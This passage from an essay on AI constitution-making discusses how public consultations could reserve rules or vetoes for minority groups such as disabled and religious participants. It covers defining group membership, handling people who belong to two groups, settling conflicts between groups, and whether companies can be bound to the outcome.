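No single design guarantees both results. Combining a reserved principle with the limited veto would guarantee both, but would require a reviewer and a rule about priority. Combining the reserved principle with the delay instead would avoid deadlock but leave the decision about the speed rule to the developer.

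### Who counts as a group, and who belongs to it

The four countries identify their groups in different ways. New Zealand lets people of Māori descent choose their electoral roll, India keeps official lists of castes and tribes, a peace agreement named Bosnia's three peoples, and Belgium uses the language groups of its politicians. An AI company that chose the groups alone could favour those that were easy to please. An outside body could apply Mansbridge's test instead, and groups it turned down could appeal. Bosnia is a reason to include the right of appeal in the rules from the start, because groups that already have a veto may not agree to share it later.

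Another problem is deciding who belongs to the group. Letting people declare their own membership respects their privacy, but outsiders can easily take over a small group. If 20 blind participants choose a reserved principle among themselves, 21 people who falsely claim to be blind can outvote them. Disability organisations could vouch for participants, but this would exclude people who don't belong to one.

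An organiser who borrowed New Zealand's system could let disabled participants choose between a reserved pool and the general one. The number of reserved principles would be proportional to how many chose the reserved pool. If 100 of 1,000 participants did, they would get one principle on a list of ten. But a pool of 20 blind participants would be entitled to only a fifth of a principle, which is the same problem that quotas have. They would need either a guaranteed minimum or a pool shared with other disabled people, who could outvote them.

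### People in two groups

A blind Muslim woman may want something that neither blind people nor Muslims in general have asked for. If she must choose one pool, she gives up her say in the other. If she can vote in both, she has more influence than someone who belongs to only one group. Splitting her vote between the pools would be fairer to everyone else, but her concern would still be a minority view in each.

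Self-government doesn't by itself protect every member of a group. Kuokkanen (2012) argues in *Self-Determination and Indigenous Women’s Rights at the Intersection of International Human Rights* that Indigenous self-determination can succeed only if it also addresses violence against Indigenous women. Deveaux warns in *Effective Deliberative Inclusion of Women* that unequal relationships in private and social life readily carry over into political discussion. For example, a disabled person who relies on a relative for daily care might not speak freely if that relative is in the room.

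Young's answer was to apply the same principle inside each group, so that a Black caucus would give specific representation to women and a women's caucus to Black people. Black women in the US Congress have done something similar, according to Mansbridge's 2023 article. They work within the Black and women's caucuses but have also created their own, including one on Black maternal health. An AI consultation could let participants form such subgroups and send proposals straight to the drafting panel. But it couldn't reserve a principle for each subgroup, because there would soon be more subgroups than places on the list.

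### When two protected groups disagree

In the earlier conflict over a prayer that a disabled friend will be healed, giving disabled and religious participants one reserved principle each would put both conflicting rules on the list, and the model would receive contradictory instructions. If each group had a veto instead, both rules might disappear, and the model would fall back on the rest of its training. The company chose that training, so mutual vetoes can return power to the company, which is another form of Mansbridge's worry about the status quo.

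Bosnia's procedure, a short negotiation followed by a court decision, would be a sensible starting point. Mansbridge observes that good negotiators look past each side's declared position to the interests behind it, and that representatives who share a group's experience are better at recognising interests nobody has yet put into words. Here, disabled delegates may mainly want the model to stop raising cures unprompted, while religious delegates want it to respect a user's own request. The model could write the prayer when asked but never suggest it. If the delegates couldn't agree, an independent reviewer would have to decide against one of the groups.

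### Whether the company must obey

In *A New Research Agenda for AI Constitutionalism*, Frazier (2026) writes that AI companies draft their constitutions in private and enforce them without outside oversight. The agenda comes from a working group of scholars and practitioners, who ask what gives any process "the right to bind a private actor". It doesn't propose reserved seats or vetoes.

A company can bind itself to some extent. Meta has promised to carry out its Oversight Board's decisions on individual posts unless doing so would break the law. It treats the Board's broader policy recommendations as advice, but has committed to answering them publicly. For AI rules, a veto would resemble the commitment on individual posts, and a delay with reasons would resemble the commitment to answer recommendations. A company could also sign a contract with the groups concerned, which they could enforce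 in court, or a legislature could require a procedure.

A company's promise to accept the resulting rules is worth more if made before the vote, when the company doesn't yet know what they will be. Even then, a company that can rewrite its own procedure can remove a group's rights more easily than New Zealand's Parliament can abolish the Māori seats, because the company doesn't answer to voters.

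A model may also fail to follow a rule that is on the list, and the 2023 experiment with a public constitution couldn't directly measure how often this happens. Disabled delegates who won a place for the access rule would therefore need the right to test the finished model with a screen reader and to have the company publish their findings.
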